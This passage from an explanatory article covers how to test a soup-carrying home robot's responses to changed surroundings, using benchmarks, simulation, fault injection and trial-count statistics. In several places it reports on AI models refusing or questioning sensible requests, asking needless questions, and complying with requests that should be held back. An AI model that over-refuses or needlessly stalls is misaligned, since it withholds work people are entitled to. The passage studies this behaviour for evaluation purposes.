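| Someone carries a basket in and out again | Carry on | False alarm |
| Someone turns the living-room sofa round | Carry on | Needless look or question |
| Someone moves the chair to the other wall, leaving the middle clear | Carry on and correct the map | Needless stop |
| A basket is in plain view, with room to pass | Slow down and steer round it | Collision or giving up |
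| A basket fills the width of the hallway | Stop early and ask someone to move it | Trying to squeeze past |
| A basket is just past a blind corner | Slow down and look before turning | Late braking |
| A low box is on floor that the tray will hide | Notice it from further back | Driving over floor it hasn't checked |
| Someone shuts the bedroom door | Wait clear of the door and ask | Waiting where the door would hit the bowl |
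| Someone adds a second table to the bedroom | Ask which table to use | Guessing |
| Someone puts a basket down after the robot has set off | Brake in time | Relying on an earlier look |

Each row needs several versions, because a robot that notices a white basket on a dark floor may miss a grey one on a grey floor. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, changing only the details of an event, such as how a camera shifted, could alter a model's success rate by up to 36 points.

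Timing needs its own trials because many of the models in those tests plan several movements at once, so they can carry out movements chosen before the change. Letting them look more often did not remove the loss at any interval the researchers tried.

The robot should carry on in at least three of the ten rows. Yeke, Temirel and colleagues (2026), in *The Yes-Man Syndrome*, show why such rows are needed. They gave VLMs 6,069 instructions that a robot should not carry out as stated, such as "Give me the rubber duck" when there is no duck. The best model held back on only 39 per cent of them. New instructions and examples in the prompt raised another model's rate from 18 to 94 per cent on a smaller set. But a model that refused every request would score 100 per cent, so the test can't show whether the new prompt also made the model refuse sensible requests. *When Robots Should Say "I Don't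 Know"* (2025) avoids this problem by mixing questions that a robot can answer with ones it can't. In that study, about a third of 500 questions people asked about indoor videos were too ambiguous to answer.

Some situations have more than one right response. In 90 of the 150 borderline cases in *Proactive Robot Assistance via Event-Driven Reasoning over State Changes* (2026), the researchers accepted either helping or waiting. The soup robot's list should also allow more than one answer if, for example, looking and asking would take about the same effort.

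Hindsight can also make a good decision look bad. If there is a 25 per cent chance that a basket is on the floor, the robot should look, even though it will usually find the floor clear. A tester should therefore judge a policy by its average outcome over many trials, and not count every look that finds nothing as an error.

That average depends on how often the tester makes a change. Suppose the robot detects 90 per cent of baskets and raises a false alarm in 5 per cent of clear hallways. If half the trials have a basket, 18 out of 19 alarms are correct. In a home where the hallway is blocked 5 per cent of the time, slightly fewer than half of the alarms are correct. The tester can save time by making changes often, but should then recalculate the totals for the rate expected at home.

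### Benchmarks that score the response

In *RESCUE*, Ahmedt-Aristizabal, Khamis and colleagues (2026) tested whether acting on an alarm helps. They saved the complete state of a simulated robot arm at regular points during each task. From the same saved state, they could let the arm continue or make it follow a short recovery routine, and compare the results. They separately calculated the loss from stopping and starting again.

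In one study, researchers called a moment recoverable if the chance of success from there was at least 50 per cent, by a cautious estimate. In one group of 66 failed runs, 14 had such a moment if the arm just continued, and 34 did if it could also use a recovery routine. In other groups, the routine made success less likely. An alarm's value therefore depends on what the robot does next, which detection scores don't measure.

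Ahmedt-Aristizabal and colleagues also worked out how many false alarms a robot can afford. In simplified form, the break-even rate is

f = p/(1 − p) × dS/F

where p is the share of runs that would fail, d is the share of those that the alarm catches, S is the average saving from stopping a failing run, and F is the average cost of interrupting a good one. For the soup robot, let p be 0.05 and d be 0.9. Stopping instead of colliding saves 40, and a needless stop costs 20. The robot can then afford false alarms on about 9.5 per cent of its good trips.

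In the researchers' own tests, even a detector that caught every failure would be worth using only if its false-alarm rate was no higher than 2.0 to 3.3 per cent. The real alarms passed 61 of 75 comparisons based on ordinary detection and timing measures, but none of the 15 that tested whether using them was better than never intervening. These limits are strict partly because every failed run ran out of time, so stopping early saved only a few seconds of simulated work. Stopping matters more when a robot could scald someone, so more false alarms would be acceptable.

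Other recent benchmarks score software agents, rather than robots, on their decisions to ask. *Asking Earns Nothing* (2026) uses 223 pairs of requests, one complete and one with a necessary detail missing. The agent should act on the complete request and hold back on the other. An agent that always acts scores 50 per cent, and so does one that never acts. The pairs came from a benchmark that gave no credit for asking. Adding one line that pushed a model towards acting raised its score on that earlier benchmark by 13.5 to 23.5 points without measurably improving its decisions. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (2026) lowers an agent's score for unnecessary questions, so an agent can't do well by asking about everything.

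*DelegationBench* (2026) found that every model it tested stopped to ask less often when doing a task than when judging whether someone should ask. Questioning the soup robot's language model about hypothetical baskets is therefore a poor substitute for testing the robot while it drives.

None of these benchmarks gives a robot an outdated map of a home and scores whether it carries on, looks, asks or stops. A tester could build such a benchmark by combining the matched changes of *LIBERO-MAX*, the required observations of *ROAM-Bench* and the saved moments of *RESCUE*.

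### Recordings of repeat visits

Recordings let researchers compare several methods on the same sensor data, including its real noise. For POCD, Qian and colleagues recorded 18 drives through a warehouse. Between drives, people added, removed, shifted or turned box walls and fences. Each drive begins and ends at the same marker, so researchers can join several into one long route where the scene changes partway through. The public 3RScan collection resembles a home more closely, with 1,482 scans of 478 indoor scenes, but it lacks the wheel and motion readings that a robot would have.

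A recording can show whether software would have noticed a change, but not what would have happened if the robot had looked again, because the recording contains only what the camera saw along its original path. A recording also can't test stopping or asking.

The correct map may also be uncertain. The warehouse recordings came without one, so the researchers made a reference for each method by running that method on the final layout alone. If a method always misses a certain kind of object, the object is missing from both maps and doesn't count as an error. A map can also seem accurate because the robot saw so little. In their 2026 tests of camera aiming, Qian and colleagues note that some methods scored well on precision mainly because they left much of the hidden obstacles unobserved.

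### Simulated homes

In a simulator, researchers know the exact state of the world and nobody can get hurt. They can run thousands of matched pairs of trials overnight and let the robot act on what it sees. The 27 environments in Ran and colleagues' benchmark have up to 13 rooms and 604 objects. Sun and Zhang tested every model on the same 50 starting layouts, though in a simple grid world.

The robot has to drive its routes in the simulator, not just plan them, because most of the benefit of Ghosh's cautious routes disappeared when the robot drove them. The test's designers also have to make up how often people move things and how they answer questions. If the simulated owner always replies correctly within ten seconds, the test will favour a robot that asks too much.

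### Injected faults

A tester can also interfere with the robot instead of changing the hallway. If the tester turns the robot's estimated heading by 5 degrees, the robot should correct the heading, and any change it reports in the hallway is a false alarm. Blurring the camera for three seconds imitates steam from the bowl. The tester can also delay the depth readings, cut the Wi-Fi just after the robot asks a question, or have someone answer "clear" when there is a basket.

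In Zhang and colleagues' experiments, one model's success rate fell from 43.4 to 0.3 per cent when the simulator added sensor noise partway through the task. Another model was most sensitive to a shifted camera.

Some trials should combine an injected fault with a real change in the surroundings, because a robot that blames every mismatch on its own position will miss the change. Injected faults test only how the robot handles problems that testers anticipated. They don't measure how often those problems occur, so estimating a failure rate also requires records from working robots.

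### Automated search for failures

Suppose the robot fails to detect a basket in only one arrangement out of 500, such as a dark basket on a dark rug just past the corner at dusk. A test of 300 random arrangements would leave that one out about 55 per cent of the time. A search program can find it sooner by starting with random arrangements, keeping those in which the robot came closest to a collision, changing them slightly and trying again.

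Because the program looks for bad cases, the share of its trials that end in a collision can't be used to estimate the risk at home. Some of the collisions it finds may also depend on errors in the simulator, such as a basket half sunk into a wall, so someone should recreate the worst cases with a real robot. If the search finds nothing, that is reassuring only about the conditions it was allowed to vary. For example, a program that moves baskets but never changes the lighting won't find the problem at dusk.

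### How many trials are enough

Suppose the soup robot completes 300 independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate were 1 per cent, the chance of such a clean record would be

0.99³⁰⁰ = 0.049

or about 5 per cent. The tester can therefore say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 1 per cent. For other numbers of trials, n, the limit is roughly 3/n as long as there are no failures. One failure in 300 raises it to about 1.6 per cent.

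A failure limit of 1 per cent still allows about 11 failures a year for a robot that makes three deliveries a day. To support a claim that the robot fails no more than once in ten years, a tester would need about 33,000 trials without a failure. Few people will run that many with a real robot, so claims about rare accidents have to rest partly on simulation and on the robot's design, such as a speed limit that lets it stop in time.

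The calculation also requires independent trials, but repeated runs in one room are not independent. If the robot can see the basket from the kitchen door today, it can probably see it from there tomorrow. Shrote and colleagues' robot usually gave the same answer each time it returned to the same place.

If a tester does m runs in each room, and results from the same room have a correlation of r, then n runs are worth roughly

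n / (1 + (m − 1)r)

independent ones. Suppose the 300 clean trials were 30 runs in each of ten hallways, and r is 0.5. They are then worth about 19 independent trials, and the 95 per cent limit on the failure rate rises from 1 per cent to about 14 per cent. If every run in a hallway always ends the same way, there are really only ten trials, and the limit is about 26 per cent.

When no run fails, r can't be measured, because every result is the same. The cautious approach is to count hallways instead of runs, and to spend extra time on new hallways before repeating old ones. In Luo and colleagues' experiments, for example, each model did 2,910 runs with each type of prompt, but in only 291 different scenes, built from 97 tasks.

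The same applies to types of change. If 300 trials with no failures are spread evenly over the ten rows of the soup table, each row gets only 30. The upper limit on the failure rate for the basket past the blind corner is then about 10 per cent, even if every trial took place in a different home.

### From simulation to a real home

Luo and colleagues warn that their simulator doesn't fully capture sensor noise, errors in the robot's movements, how objects bend, or real damage. A soup test adds steam, sloshing liquid and reflections from a wet floor. People are even harder to simulate because they step over the basket, move it while the robot is deciding what to do, or call out an answer from another room.

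A tester can measure part of this gap by building a copy of one real hallway in the simulator and running the same 50 arrangements in both. If the robot passes 48 in simulation and 40 in the real hallway, the real failure rate is five times the simulated one. The arrangements where the results differ show what the simulator leaves out. Even if the results match in one hallway, they may not match in a home with glass doors.

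Early real trials should use cool water instead of soup, with a foam basket and no children or pets nearby. Later trials need to run in homes for weeks, long enough to show whether owners stop answering the robot's questions carefully.

At home, nobody measures where everything is before each trip, so a tester can easily overlook changes the robot missed. With the household's permission, a fixed depth camera in the hallway could provide a record to compare with the robot's. Otherwise, the robot can re-survey the hallway with an empty tray after a delivery, though it may again miss something it failed to detect the first time, such as a glass table. The tester should log near misses too, since they happen more often than spills.

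The households that volunteer may also be tidier, or more patient with robots, than most. If the maker changes the object detector after the trials, the old results are weak evidence about the new version, so the maker should repeat the matched tests, including some in hallways that nobody used to develop the change.
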